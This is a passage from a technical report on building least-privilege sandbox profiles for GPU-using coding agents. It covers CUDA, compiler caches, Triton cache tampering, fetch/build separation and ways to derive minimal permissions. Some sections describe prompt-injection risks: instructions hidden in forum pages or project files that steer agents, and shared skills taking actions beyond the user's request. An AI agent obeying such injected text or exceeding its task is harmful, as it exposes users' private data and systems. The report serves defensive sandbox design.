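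| Add a setting to the profile | Makes the grant visible and optional | Helps only users who know that this call is the problem |

The first repair uses the flag `MFD_NOEXEC_SEAL`, which creates the file without execute permission and prevents anyone from adding that permission later (Verkamp and Xu, *Introduction of non-executable mfd*). A seccomp filter can check for the flag but can't add it, and an existing driver may set neither this flag nor its opposite, `MFD_EXEC`.

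The kernel has a setting that deals with older programs of this kind. If whoever creates the sandbox sets `vm.memfd_noexec` to 1, the kernel treats a call with neither flag as a request for a non-executable file. The filter then only has to refuse explicit requests for an executable one:

```text
set vm.memfd_noexec = 1 for the sandbox

program calls memfd_create(name, flags)
if flags include MFD_EXEC:   refuse
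otherwise:                   create a non-executable file
```

This seems better than any of the three proposals, provided the driver doesn't need an executable file. It still wouldn't stop a running program from loading code from a memory file into itself.

Even an unrestricted grant would be a modest risk for a coding agent, which can usually run programs from its project directory anyway. The main difference is that a program run from memory leaves no file to examine afterwards. The block makes more sense for an agent that should run only programs already installed in read-only directories.

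OpenShell does not appear to have adopted any of the three repairs. According to NVIDIA's security guide in November 2026, OpenShell still blocked every `memfd_create` call, and users couldn't change the filter. Anyone whose CUDA program needs the call must therefore modify OpenShell or use another sandbox.

### A working `nvidia-smi` and a vague error

In the second case, `nvidia-smi` worked while CUDA failed. This command-line tool lists the cards and details such as their temperature and memory use, which it gets through NVIDIA's management library, NVML. It doesn't start CUDA, so it can succeed without the thread-name files, in-memory files or node for shared GPU memory that a CUDA program may need. Vulkan, a graphics interface, also worked in that sandbox.

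The roadmap for GPU support in OpenShell also separates tests based on `nvidia-smi`, which check whether the sandbox can detect the right card, from a test that runs a CUDA program. A good first test for the recommendation model would be to multiply two small matrices on the card and check the answer. The agent's real program may need more than this test covers, as the conflicting results for `memfd_create` suggest.

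CUDA error 304, `cudaErrorOperatingSystem`, indicates only that an operating-system call failed or isn't supported. The kernel returns a more specific error for each refused call, but CUDA's message doesn't include it or name the file or system call involved. A read-only `/proc` and a blocked system call can therefore produce the same message, so it is little help in finding the missing permission.

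The sandbox can also block the tools that would reveal the cause. The user in the second case couldn't run `strace`, which lists a program's system calls, because OpenShell's filter blocks the debugging call that `strace` relies on. Turning off one layer at a time narrowed the search, but testing a different file rule or system-call rule requires a new sandbox each time.

When the cause is this hard to find, people may turn the sandbox off. For example, one video driver for Firefox uses CUDA and couldn't start inside the browser's sandbox. According to a Mozilla bug report, the driver's instructions suggested turning off the sandbox for web content. A contributor recommended disabling only the sandbox around the separate media-decoding process, which was less dangerous but still removed far more protection than granting the one missing permission would have.

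### Shared memory and driver libraries

Many GPU programs use several processes. When the shop's agent trains the recommendation model with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, some processes may prepare data while another sends it to the GPU. They often exchange the data through shared memory, which appears as files under `/dev/shm`. The web shop's short profile doesn't list this directory, so training may fail when the agent loads data in separate processes, even if a single-process test succeeded.

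The profile can make `/dev/shm` writable, but it should give the sandbox a private instance. The host's may contain data from other programs, and sharing it would add another route out of the sandbox. The private instance also needs to be large enough, because Docker gives a container only 64 megabytes of shared memory by default, and a large batch of training data can exceed that.

System V shared memory, an older mechanism, doesn't use paths, so controlling it requires system-call rules or a separate namespace. Chromium's graphics filter allows it on Linux. The filter also shows that even browser developers may not know exactly what a graphics driver needs. On ordinary PCs, it permits `mmap`, the call that maps files and devices into a program's memory, with any options, because NVIDIA's driver uses some that the browser's basic filter doesn't allow. It also permits every use of `mprotect`,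 which changes memory permissions, and the developers note in a comment that they don't yet know which unusual flags were involved.

A CUDA program also needs NVIDIA's driver libraries, which translate its requests into commands for the kernel driver. These libraries must match the driver on the host, so container tools normally supply the host's copies instead of those in the image. If an administrator updates the host's driver while a container keeps the old libraries, GPU programs may fail until someone recreates the container. `nvidia-smi` is a useful test because it usually reports the mismatch clearly.

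The software that supplies the libraries can fail too. For *fix(gpu): add Tegra/Jetson GPU support* (Lezar, 2026), a colleague tested OpenShell on a Jetson Thor, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. The standard device plugin, which tells the container system about available GPUs, detected the machine but supplied no device nodes or libraries, and PyTorch reported that CUDA was unavailable. With a modified plugin, PyTorch completed a matrix multiplication on the GPU. The modified plugin required a newer version of NVIDIA's container toolkit, because the older one didn't recognise an option and the container failed to start.

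Unlike the device nodes, these libraries usually only have to be readable. They should stay read-only, because every GPU program in the sandbox loads them and an altered copy would affect all of those programs. The profile's author should also check where the container tool has put the libraries. A rule for `/usr` covers the usual locations, but some systems use other directories.

### Caches and performance counters

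CUDA programs often contain code in an intermediate form, which the driver compiles for the installed card the first time the program runs. The driver stores the result in a cache, normally in the user's home directory. If the profile makes that directory read-only, the program usually still works, but the driver has to compile the code again at each start. The delay can be long enough to look like a hang, and the program may print no error about the refused write.

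An environment variable can move the cache into the project or scratch directory, or turn it off. Mozilla turned off a similar cache for NVIDIA's graphics driver in one of Firefox's sandboxed processes, because that process only decoded video and had little use for it. An agent that runs the same GPU program hundreds of times benefits much more from a cache. The agent should have its own, since the cache contains executable code that another program might load.

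Performance counters are the hardest of these needs to meet safely. They record events on the card, such as how often a program waits for memory. An agent that tunes GPU kernels (functions that run on the card, not the operating system's kernel) can measure run time without the counters, but they help explain why one version is slower than another. NVIDIA's driver restricts them to administrators by default because they can reveal what other users' programs are doing on the same card.

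An administrator can open the GPU's performance counters to every account on the machine or give the container an extra administrative privilege. Either option allows far more than one agent needs to profile its own program. OpenShell separately blocks `perf_event_open`, the Linux call for processor and kernel counters, and NVIDIA warns that such calls give a program raw access to the kernel. An agent that needs only run times shouldn't have access to either kind of counter. If it needs the GPU counters, it is safest on a machine whose GPU nobody else uses, where it has no other programs to observe.

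### NVIDIA's statement about GPU access

NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* says that the `--gpu` option "does not modify or relax any aspect of the declared policy". The page is dated June 11, 2026, eight days after OpenShell began making `/proc` writable for every GPU sandbox. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* made a similar claim in March.

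The statement is true in a narrow sense, because the user doesn't have to edit the profile, and Landlock, the system-call filter and the network proxy all stay on. But OpenShell adds the GPU's device nodes to the writable paths and changes `/proc` from read-only to read-write. G therefore grows while the user's file stays the same, and someone who reviews only that file will underestimate the agent's rights. The GPU instructions in NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes* tell users to add `--gpu` but don't mention these changes.

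The `--gpu` option can also grant more hardware than the task needs. According to OpenShell's roadmap, with the container tools Docker and Podman, it passed in every GPU on the machine by default, and the goal is to pass in only one. User namespaces, which limit what an agent could do after escaping its container, may be unavailable with a GPU. NVIDIA recommends them for clusters without GPUs but says that nobody has verified that they work with its GPU plugin.

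A past successful run is also weak evidence that a profile is compatible with CUDA. In April, an OpenShell developer commented on Lezar's Jetson change that, until a recent fix, OpenShell had often failed to apply Landlock rules correctly. The developer expected GPU profiles to need changes now that the rules were being applied. A CUDA program that ran before the fix may have succeeded only because the file rules weren't enforced.

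Adding a permission automatically is reasonable when every CUDA program needs it, since few users would guess that a GPU requires writable thread names. But the user's profile doesn't show the addition. For this reason, a reviewer of Lezar's change liked the idea of an explicit setting, so that the policy would list everything OpenShell allows. Until OpenShell has such a setting, anyone reviewing a GPU sandbox should check the start-up log as well as the profile.

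## Why compilers strain path and execution rules

Once CUDA starts inside the sandbox, the agent speeding up the web shop's recommendation model can run existing GPU programs. To write faster ones it needs a compiler, and compilers conflict with a common safeguard: no place on the disk should be both writable and executable. Engineers call this rule W^X, for "write xor execute". For the paths in a profile, it amounts to:

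```text
for every path p:   not (can_write(p) and can_execute(p))
```

The rule suits most software. An attacker who tricks a photo viewer into saving a file gains much less if the viewer can't then run that file. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, apps built for Android 10 or later can't directly run programs stored in their own writable home directory.

Grote (2019), in *API 29*, described the effect on Briar, a messaging app that unpacked the anonymity program Tor into its data directory and started it there. Grote proposed shipping Tor among the app's installed libraries, which the app can run but not change. A compiler can't use that remedy, because the programs it produces don't exist when the compiler is installed.

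### One build with `nvcc`

NVIDIA's compiler for CUDA programs, `nvcc`, leaves most of the work to other programs. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Compile Times for CUDA C++* and the NVIDIA manual for `nvcc` describe the stages. For a source file called `rank.cu`, they are roughly:

```text
gcc           prepares the source for the GPU side
cicc          compiles the GPU functions to PTX, an intermediate code
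ptxas         turns the PTX into machine code for one type of card
fatbinary     packs the results into one file
gcc           prepares the source again for the processor side
cudafe++      rewrites CUDA's additions as standard C++
g++           compiles that C++ with the GPU code inside
nvlink, g++   link everything into the program "rank"
```

These programs read files from many places. Headers alone may come from the CUDA toolkit, the C++ compiler, the operating system and any libraries the project uses. Intermediate files go to the directory named in the `TMPDIR` variable, or to `/tmp` if nobody has set it, and `nvcc` deletes them before it finishes. The build therefore needs these rights:

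| Place | Read | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA toolkit | Yes | No | Yes |
| System compilers, headers and libraries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Project source | Yes | No | No |
| Temporary directory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output directory | Yes | Yes | Only to run the result |

Only the output directory breaks W^X, and only when the agent runs what it has built. A launcher could use one profile for building, in which the output directory is writable but not executable, and another for testing, in which it is executable but read-only. This conflicts with many build systems, which compile and run small test programs to find out what the machine supports. The split prevents a program under test from rewriting itself or other files in the output directory, but the agent can still run code it wrote.

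`nvcc` can compile for a given type of GPU without one present. A build stage can therefore run without access to the GPU's device nodes, which would expose flaws in the driver.

Granting the execute right to the whole toolkit directory is more durable than granting it only to the individual programs listed above. NVIDIA warns that the tools inside `nvcc` may change with any toolkit release, so a list of programs could break at the next upgrade. The `--dryrun` option helps with diagnosis by printing the current commands without running them.

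In July 2026 a developer reported that Landlock refused to run a program despite a rule that allowed it. Noack (2026), in *Landlock denies LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_EXECUTE despite a correctly-anchored PathBeneath rule*, traced the refusal to the dynamic loader, a system program that most Linux programs need to start. The loader must have the execute right too, but the code it loads needs only the read right, so a short execution list that includes the loader restricts less than it seems to.

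### Triton and PyTorch compile during the run

Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels, compiles each kernel when a program first calls it. PyTorch can also compile C++ and CUDA code while a program runs. Models that write GPU code already work with both. In *InCoder-32B*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated training data for a coding model in an environment that runs `nvcc` through PyTorch and compiles Triton kernels at the first call, because kernel engineers work that way.

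When the recommendation program first calls a Triton kernel, Triton computes a key from the kernel's source, the type of card, the compiler options and its own version. It then looks in `~/.triton/cache` for a directory named after that key. If there isn't one, Triton translates the Python function through several intermediate forms into PTX and then machine code, and by default it saves every stage, as Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) explains.

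Triton also needs a small library on the processor side that passes data to the GPU driver and launches the kernel. The source code of Triton, in a version adapted for Huawei's Ascend chips, handles this library as follows:

```text
if the cache has a copy that loads:   use it and stop
find a C compiler (the CC variable, else gcc, else clang)
write C source to a new temporary directory
compile it there into a shared library
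copy the library into the cache
load it from the cache into the running Python process
```

A program written entirely in Python can therefore fail because the sandbox has no C compiler.

Loading the library also shows that W^X may achieve little. The read right is enough here too, so a profile that withholds the execute right from the cache nominally obeys W^X but still lets the agent run code it has just written. Mounting the cache directory with the `noexec` option is stricter, because the kernel then refuses to start programs from it or map its libraries as code. Triton fails if its cache is on such a mount, but it still works if only `/tmp` is, because it builds the library there and then loads the copy in the cache.

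PyTorch's runtime extensions involve more programs. According to PyTorch's *torch.utils.cpp_extension*, the `load` function writes instructions for the build tool Ninja, which compiles C++ files with the system compiler and CUDA files with `nvcc`. PyTorch then loads the resulting library into the running process. A related function accepts source code as text, so a Python script can contain the C++ code it compiles.

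By default, Ninja runs two more parallel jobs than the machine has processors, which may exceed a sandbox's limit on memory or processes. The `MAX_JOBS` variable lowers the number. PyTorch compiles by default for the GPUs it detects, so a build stage without a GPU should name the GPU type in `TORCH_CUDA_ARCH_LIST`.

| Place | Triton kernel | PyTorch extension |
|---|---|---|
| Python and its packages | Read, execute | Read, execute |
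| System compilers and headers | Read, execute | Read, execute |
| CUDA toolkit | Usually nothing, as Triton includes its own `ptxas` | Read, execute |
| Temporary directory | Read, write | Read, write |
| Cache or build directory | Read, write, and no `noexec` | Read, write, and no `noexec` |

### Who runs what the agent writes

For an agent with a compiler, a more useful rule than W^X concerns who runs the output:

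```text
if the agent can write p, no process with more rights than the agent
may execute or load p
```

A program that the agent compiles and runs under its own profile has the same rights as the agent, so it adds little risk. The risk grows when the developer's shell, another session or a company build server uses the compiled file.

The Landlock rules in ai-jail, a sandbox for coding agents built on bubblewrap and Landlock, have only two levels. Read-only paths also get the execute right, and writable paths get every right. The project, the home directory and `/tmp` are therefore both writable and executable. Strict mode makes the project read-only but leaves `/tmp` writable and executable. Comments in the source code cite compilers, language runtimes and package managers as the reason for a writable `/tmp`.

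This breaks W^X but mostly satisfies the second rule, because ai-jail gives the agent an empty home directory that lasts only for the session. The exceptions are some real directories, including `.cargo`, `.npm` and `.cache`, that ai-jail mounts as writable so that tools can reuse their caches. PyTorch's manual says extensions go into the temporary folder by default, but its source code puts them in the user's cache directory, which on Linux is normally `.cache`. An agent could therefore leave a library there that the developer's own PyTorch program later loads outside the sandbox.

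Mounting a private directory over the real `.cache` closes this gap. Setting `TORCH_EXTENSIONS_DIR` for the agent wouldn't, because the variable only moves PyTorch's build directory, and the profile would still let the agent write to `.cache`.

### System directories or a pinned toolchain

The compilers themselves are easier to protect, because the agent only has to read and run them. The simplest approach is to grant access to whole system directories. ai-jail allows reading and execution in `/usr`, `/lib`, `/etc`, `/opt` and several others, so its profile keeps working when an upgrade moves a header or adds a tool. This also exposes everything else in those directories, and `/etc` and `/opt` sometimes contain passwords for a company's own software. ai-jail's Landlock rules also make the root directory readable, because bubblewrap needs it during set-up, which leaves bubblewrap as the only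 layer hiding files.

The alternative is a pinned toolchain image, a container image with one fixed version of each compiler, header and library. A hash identifies the image, so everyone can check that they have the same one. The profile can make the whole image readable because it contains no secrets, and a project that builds on one machine will very likely build on the next. But CUDA images often take up several gigabytes, and someone has to rebuild them for security fixes and keep them compatible with the host's GPU driver. For a company running many agents, the image is soon worth the effort. A single developer may reasonably grant access to `/usr` and a few named files in `/etc` instead.

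### Private and shared caches

Compiling takes time, so these tools cache their results for reuse. Red Hat found that start-up was about 30% faster with a preloaded Triton cache. In one attention benchmark, the program reached its full memory use after about 3 seconds with the cache and 8 without it. Red Hat suggests that team members could share a cache by pointing the `TRITON_CACHE_DIR` variable at a common directory.

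Sharing a compiler cache lets one session's output run in another. Triton's cache key is a hash of the compiler's inputs, so it changes when someone edits a kernel or upgrades Triton, but not when someone alters the compiled output. If a process with write access replaces a stored file under the same key, the next session loads the replacement. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) confirms that Triton makes no further check. Red Hat considers it unclear whether an attacker could fully exploit this, and expects corruption and denial of service.

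That caution seems right for the GPU code, where tampering would mostly produce wrong numbers. Tampering with the CPU libraries in the same cache is more serious, because an altered library runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it.

Red Hat's repair is an extension that searches a signed cache first and stops the program if a signature doesn't match. When Red Hat overwrote part of a stored kernel with random data, Triton reported an invalid signature instead of running it. The method has several limits:

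- Nobody can sign kernels as Triton compiles them. Each entry records its own file paths, so an operator has to test the kernels, copy them to their final location and sign them there.
- In Red Hat's example, the signature covers the GPU kernel but not the processor-side library.
- PyTorch and vLLM, a program for serving language models, keep their own copies of compiled kernels, and loading those copies skips the check.

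A simpler arrangement uses file permissions. A trusted job fills a shared cache that every session can read but not change, and each session saves new kernels in its own private cache. Triton can't search two caches in order without an extension such as Red Hat's, but a launcher can get much the same result by copying the shared cache into the private directory at the start of each session. The agent's own experiments would gain little from a shared writable cache, since every edit to a kernel produces a new cache key.

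Triton can also keep a shared cache of compiled kernels on another machine, using Redis, a database that many computers can use at once. The profile then needs only one more network entry, but that entry lets the agent write code that other machines will load. Redis uses its own protocol, so a proxy that checks web requests can't distinguish reads from writes. A read-only database account would stop the agent from writing to the cache, but Triton would probably fail whenever it tried to save a new kernel.

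Shared caches also cause ordinary faults. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.triton_cache_manager* documents a patch for errors that occurred when several processes built the Triton cache at once, including on some shared file systems.

### Private and common temporary directories

The web shop's short profile makes `/tmp` writable. If this is the machine's shared `/tmp`, the agent may be able to read files that the developer's other programs left there and connect to local services through sockets in that directory.

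Two agent sessions under one account may also share compiled code by accident. An older version of PyTorch stores the results of `torch.compile`, which speeds up models by compiling them, in a temporary directory called `torchinductor_` followed by the user's name. If the directory already exists, PyTorch uses it, so both sessions would use the same cache.

A private `/tmp` prevents this. Bubblewrap can provide an empty one in memory, which disappears when the session ends. A large CUDA build may fill it, so mounting a private on-disk directory at `/tmp` is often better.

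Landlock can't substitute a different directory, but a launcher that uses only Landlock can create a temporary directory for the session, set `TMPDIR` to its path and leave `/tmp` off the allowlist. `nvcc` follows that variable, as do the Python functions that Triton and PyTorch use to choose a temporary directory. If the new directory is inside the project, the build also comes closer to Su and Wen's guarantee that a command writes only in its working directory. Programs that use `/tmp` regardless of the variable will fail, but the log will show why.

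### Fetching first, building offline

Many builds begin with downloads. Package managers fetch libraries, Git fetches submodules (other repositories that the project includes), and some build scripts fetch more files without the user asking. For example, the build instructions for a version of Triton that runs on CPUs mention downloads, which by default go into the same `.triton` directory as the cache.

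Packages can also contain install scripts, which are ordinary programs that the package manager runs with all the agent's rights. If the network is open at that moment, a stranger's code can read the agent's files and has a way to send them out. Dividing the work into two stages, each with its own profile, keeps these rights apart:

```text
fetch:   network access to the registry,   package code does not run
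build:   no network access,                package code may run
```

The tests that follow should run without the network too, and Wang and Zheng would also remove write access to the directory where `npm install` put the packages.

The division works only if the fetch stage runs no package code. With `npm`, `--ignore-scripts` turns off install scripts. Python's `pip` is harder to control because even its download command may run a package's build code to find its dependencies. Restricting `pip` to prebuilt packages avoids this. When a library is available only as source, the fetch stage should run without access to the project or any credentials.

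The build stage can check the files it receives against a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. With the network off, any download hidden in a build script fails immediately, and the author can move it to the fetch stage. The maintainers of a Triton package for Nix, a package manager that normally builds without network access, had to patch in an offline setting and give the build a writable temporary home directory.

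A malicious package can still tamper with the program during the offline build, and the agent's requests to the registry can carry data out. But the package's code can no longer contact its author while it runs.

### Prebuilt images and reproducible builds

A company can run both stages in advance and give the agent an image with every dependency installed. The agent then needs no registry, and no install scripts run during its session. The image can also include compiled kernels. Red Hat's *Skip the jitters fast trusted model kernels with OCI caching* (2026) presents a tool that packs the caches of Triton and vLLM into container images, which an operator can sign. Red Hat kept compilation at run time as a fallback, because a program compiled only in advance would fail on hardware that no image covers. An agent that writes new kernels would need this fallback all the time, so even with a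 prebuilt image, its profile can omit network access but must still allow the compiler.

Reproducible builds help with a different problem, which is knowing whether a program matches its source. If the same source and tools always produce identical files, a machine that the agent can't touch can repeat the build and compare the results. `nvcc` needs two options for this. One, `--frandom-seed`, replaces the random numbers it uses in some internal names. The other, `--objdir-as-tempdir`, keeps an intermediate file's name the same between builds, because that name ends up in the compiled output. NVIDIA warns that with the second option, compiling one file with different settings in the same directory can fail or produce incorrect results. A successful comparison rules out tampering after the source was written, but someone still has to review the source.

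Fixed images slow the agent down when it has to experiment. Suppose it is testing three attention libraries for the recommendation model. Each must match the installed versions of Python, PyTorch and CUDA, and some may need to compile their own GPU code. If every attempt requires a new image and a person's approval, a ten-minute experiment can take a day. A reasonable compromise is a read-only image plus a private directory for new packages, which a separate fetch stage fills on request. Once the agent chooses a library, a trusted build adds it to the next image, and the other two are deleted when the session ends.

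## Finding the smallest profile that works

A compiler needs much the same files for every build, so a profile's author can list them once. An agent's needs depend on the commands its model chooses. Suppose the agent repairing the web shop has to fix a failing payment test. In one run it edits a single file. In another it downloads an older version of a library and compares it with the current one to see whether the library is at fault. Both runs fix the bug, but they need different access, and nobody knows beforehand which route the model will take.

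"The smallest profile that works" can mean a profile that covers only the successful run that needs the fewest permissions, which forces the agent to find that route, or one that covers every reasonable run, which grants permissions most runs never use. The usual methods of writing a profile produce something in between, often without the author choosing where.

### Recording a trial run

One method is to run the task with few restrictions, record what it uses and allow only that. The recording misses any permission the task didn't need during that run. If a task needs a permission in a fraction f of its runs, n independent recordings all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a permission needed in one run out of twenty, twenty recordings all miss it 36% of the time.

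Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, traced 100 common Linux programs over many runs with different inputs. Each program used 14 system calls on average. In later tests, simple tools such as `ls` made no new calls, but MySQL, a large database, made as many as seven that were missing from the traces, so a strict allowlist built from those traces would have blocked them.

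A recording can also grant too much. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, gave seven developers with seccomp experience an hour to confine a 115-line program that checks a server's port and logs the result. Six produced working filters, all different, which allowed between 9 and 27 system calls. One developer copied the output of `strace`. The resulting filter unnecessarily allowed calls that the program makes only while loading, and it left out the call for exiting after an error. Seven developers are a small sample, but an agent's session is far harder to predict than this short program.

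*SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) starts recording later than `strace`, at the program's own entry point after the system has loaded it, and so produces shorter lists of system calls. Nine server programs passed their test suites when restricted to those lists. The suites covered 79% of the code on average, so about a fifth of it went unrecorded.

If an agent follows an injected instruction during the trial, the recording will include the attacker's server. Whoever records the run should use trusted inputs and read the recording before turning it into a profile.

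### Adding what the log refuses

The opposite method starts with a narrow profile and adds an entry after each denial, as in OpenShell's editing cycle. The profile is too narrow at first and often becomes too broad, because a denial shows only what the agent tried, which may be more than the task needed.

The allowlist tested in *Permission Denied* (2026) was far too long for its tasks, yet it lacked most of the domains their reference solutions used. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy with a fixed list of 205 permitted domains. The reference solutions used 30 domains, only 9 of which were on the list. Blocking the other 21 was enough by itself to make just one task impossible. For the rest, a solver could get an equivalent file elsewhere, for example by installing the same R packages from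 a permitted channel.

The number of denials is no better a guide. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, mostly because the agent kept trying.

A policy can refuse too much, though. The strict policy lowered every agent's success rate by 7 to 18 percentage points and raised its cost by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks had become impossible, which explains part of the drop, but average success on the other 82 still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. When agents failed, they usually ran out of time or handed in wrong solutions rather than giving up early. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied closely, the median cost about tripled, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling its tools from source.

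Most of the added failures came from 32 tasks whose reference solution no longer worked under the policy. Where the reference solution still worked, success barely changed. This suggests a simple test, which is to replay a known solution under the new profile before any agent runs and look closely at whatever breaks. For a task without a reference solution, the commands from an earlier successful run could serve. Nobody told the agents in this study what the policy allowed. An agent that has the list of permitted hosts might waste less effort, but the study didn't test this.

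### Analysing programs before they run

Static analysis examines a program's code to list every system call it could make. It rarely misses a call that a compiled program needs, but it includes many that the program never uses. Zhan and colleagues' analysis allowed 87 of 335 system calls per program, compared with 14 in their recordings. About 39 of the 87 came from indirect calls, where the program selects a function while running, so the analysis must assume many possible targets. None of the 100 programs made any of those 39 calls in testing. The analysis still blocked about 248 calls, compared with 49 for Docker's default filter.

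Static analysis works poorly on interpreted languages and on libraries that a program loads while running, as *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) notes in a review of such tools. Agents rely on both. Analysing the Python interpreter shows what any Python script might do, which is nearly everything, and the script itself doesn't exist until the agent writes it. Static analysis is more useful for the fixed programs in a profile, such as `curl`, but even there it mainly identifies system calls, since file paths and host names usually reach the program as data.

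### Rules written by a language model

A language model can read a program's source and documentation and propose a profile for someone to review. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) did this for 296 MCP tool servers. One model wrote five drafts for each server, and a second model merged them. Bühler and colleagues then asked the maintainers of 96 servers to check the results.

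The reported accuracy was 80.9%, or 17 correct lists out of the 21 that maintainers accepted or rejected. Another four lists were still under discussion, and 71 maintainers never answered. No one reported a missing permission. The errors were unneeded permissions, such as reading files for a server that only called web services. The lists named only kinds of access, such as reading files, and left the user to choose the directory when the server started, which is often the harder decision.

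Access rules written by a model can be valid but wrong. *Reparo* (2026) got 99–100% of its generated access policies into valid form by feeding errors back to the model, but validity only means that the policy software accepts the text. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested whether policies had the intended meaning and found that when a model wrote each policy in one attempt, 62.5% of those meant to deny something failed to deny it. Another common error turned a rule about "the assigned nurse" into one about every nurse. These policies were for business applications. A pure allowlist avoids the first error because it has no deny rules, but the second could easily occur in a sandbox profile, for instance if a rule allows a whole code host when the author meant one repository. The task would still succeed, so a reviewer should also test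 that the sandbox blocks a few actions it should block.

### Taking entries away

All four methods can leave surplus entries, and only a deliberate attempt to remove them will find those. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, run a task once with all its permissions and then once without each of them in turn. Their criterion has three parts:

```text
permission p is unnecessary for this task if
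    the result passes its tests with every permission,
    the result passes its tests without p, and
    removing p really takes some access away
```

The third part detects overlapping entries. If the profile allows reading both a directory and a file inside it, the agent can still read the file after you delete the file's own entry, so you can't tell from a successful run whether the task needs the file.

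Shi and colleagues built the method to find malicious instructions in the files that tell coding agents about a project. It flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at about 22 cents per file. But every test used the same small task, renaming one Python function, which needs almost no extra permissions, so results on larger jobs may be much less clear.

Testing each permission by removing it alone may not give the smallest profile. Suppose the agent has two editing tools and needs only one of them. The task succeeds when either tool is removed, so both seem unnecessary, but it fails when both are removed. The profile's author can avoid this by making each successful removal permanent before trying the next. The task then needs every permission left in the final profile, but the profile's size can still depend on the order of removal. If a task needs either A or both B and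 C, removing A first leaves B and C, even though A alone would be enough. A failed run is also weak evidence that a permission is necessary, because an agent sometimes fails by chance.

*SkillScope* (Wu, 2026) found that 6,590 of 68,312 shared agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, took actions beyond what the user's request called for. In tests, constraining the skills cut such actions by 89%, and the legitimate tasks still finished.

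### Tightening over time

Even a profile with no surplus for the whole session allows more than the agent needs at any one moment. SysComb, the tracing tool, can enforce a different list of system calls in each phase of a program's life. Rossi and colleagues divided the nine servers' work into starting up, waiting for connections, serving requests and shutting down. They compared two approaches with a single list for the whole run:

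| Phase | Fewer calls if the list can only shrink | Fewer calls if each phase has its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | 0% | 35% |
| Waiting | 12% | 48% |
| Serving | 21% | 22% |
| Shutting down | 76% | 76% |

An allowlist that can only shrink must start with everything that later phases need. Separate lists for each phase are shorter but can restore a permission later, which an attacker might exploit by steering the program into a more permissive phase. SysComb limits this by allowing only the phase changes specified in its policy. Using a separate list while serving requests improved protection against 17 of 45 recent kernel flaws.

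Permissions that can only shrink suit a server, which starts once and then serves requests. A coding agent edits, compiles, tests and then edits again, so if it dropped its permission to edit before the first test, it couldn't make further changes. It is better to run each stage in a new process with its own profile, so the agent can return to an earlier stage without any running process gaining permissions.

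Rules can also depend on what the agent has already done. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy language for writing rules like this for tool calls. Such a rule could allow web requests until the agent reads a customer file and refuse them afterwards.

### Sandlock's two layers

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng presented in May 2026, supports both tightening and separate stages. Its design assigns each decision to the earliest point that can make it reliably:

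```text
start a child process
in the child: apply the Landlock rules and system-call filter
wait until the supervisor is ready
start the agent's command

for each request the command makes:
    a fixed rule settles it:            the kernel answers
    it depends on a run-time value:     the supervisor answers
    neither can settle it safely:       refuse
```

Readable paths, writable paths and permitted ports are fixed before the command starts, so the kernel enforces them without the supervisor. The supervisor handles requests such as connecting to a named host, starting another process or writing to a file whose changes the user wants to review first. The agent's runtime can attach a function that receives some of these requests and tightens the limits for the rest of the run.

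Stages are for a danger that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": one process that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside. Many legitimate tasks need all three, but not necessarily in one process. If the web shop's agent has to look up a bug mentioned on a public forum, Sandlock can join two stages with a pipe:

```text
reader:   reads the saved forum page     no network, no private files
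   |
   pipe
   |
sender:   contacts the bug tracker       cannot open the forum page
```

An instruction hidden in the forum page may mislead the reader, but the reader can't contact anyone. The author can also limit what the reader passes on by making the sender accept only a bug number.

The separation also fails if the model that writes the sender's commands sees the forum text, because the hidden instruction then reaches the stage with network access. Wang and Zheng leave this part of the design to the pipeline's author. Sandlock enforces the boundaries between stages but can't check whether they are in the right places.

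The performance figures are good for short commands:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of no sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of no sandbox |
| Redis delay that 99% of requests stay under | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |

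The test machine had a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory, and ran Linux 6.18. The start-up time is the median of 20 runs. The Redis figures are medians of five runs, each with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients and 256-byte values. Docker ran in its usual mode, with root privileges.

Redis is a favourable test because it works mostly over connections that are already open, and these rarely involve the supervisor. A compiler, by contrast, opens hundreds of files, and each one goes through the supervisor if the user has asked to review changes before keeping them. Wang and Zheng give no build times for that case, and they leave a systematic compatibility study for later.

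Their design does not cover kernel flaws, side channels, attackers who already have administrator rights, or deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. They recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers on one machine. Even a memory limit that looks generous could stop a GPU program that is behaving normally, because the limit counts the address space a program requests, and CUDA programs commonly reserve far more than they use.

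### A complete profile for one CUDA task

Suppose the agent working on the shop's recommendation model must write a faster ranking function in CUDA, compile it and time it. Several colleagues share the workstation it uses, which has two NVIDIA cards. The agent's runtime and the connection to its language model stay outside the sandbox, so the profile covers only shell commands. The function needs one published source library. The project directory contains `src` for source code, `lib` for the library, `tmp` for intermediate files and `out` for the compiled program.

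| | Grant | Reason | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read and run `/usr`, `/lib` and `/lib64`, and read `/etc/ld.so.cache` | The shell, compilers, headers and driver libraries | The agent can run any installed program, within this profile |
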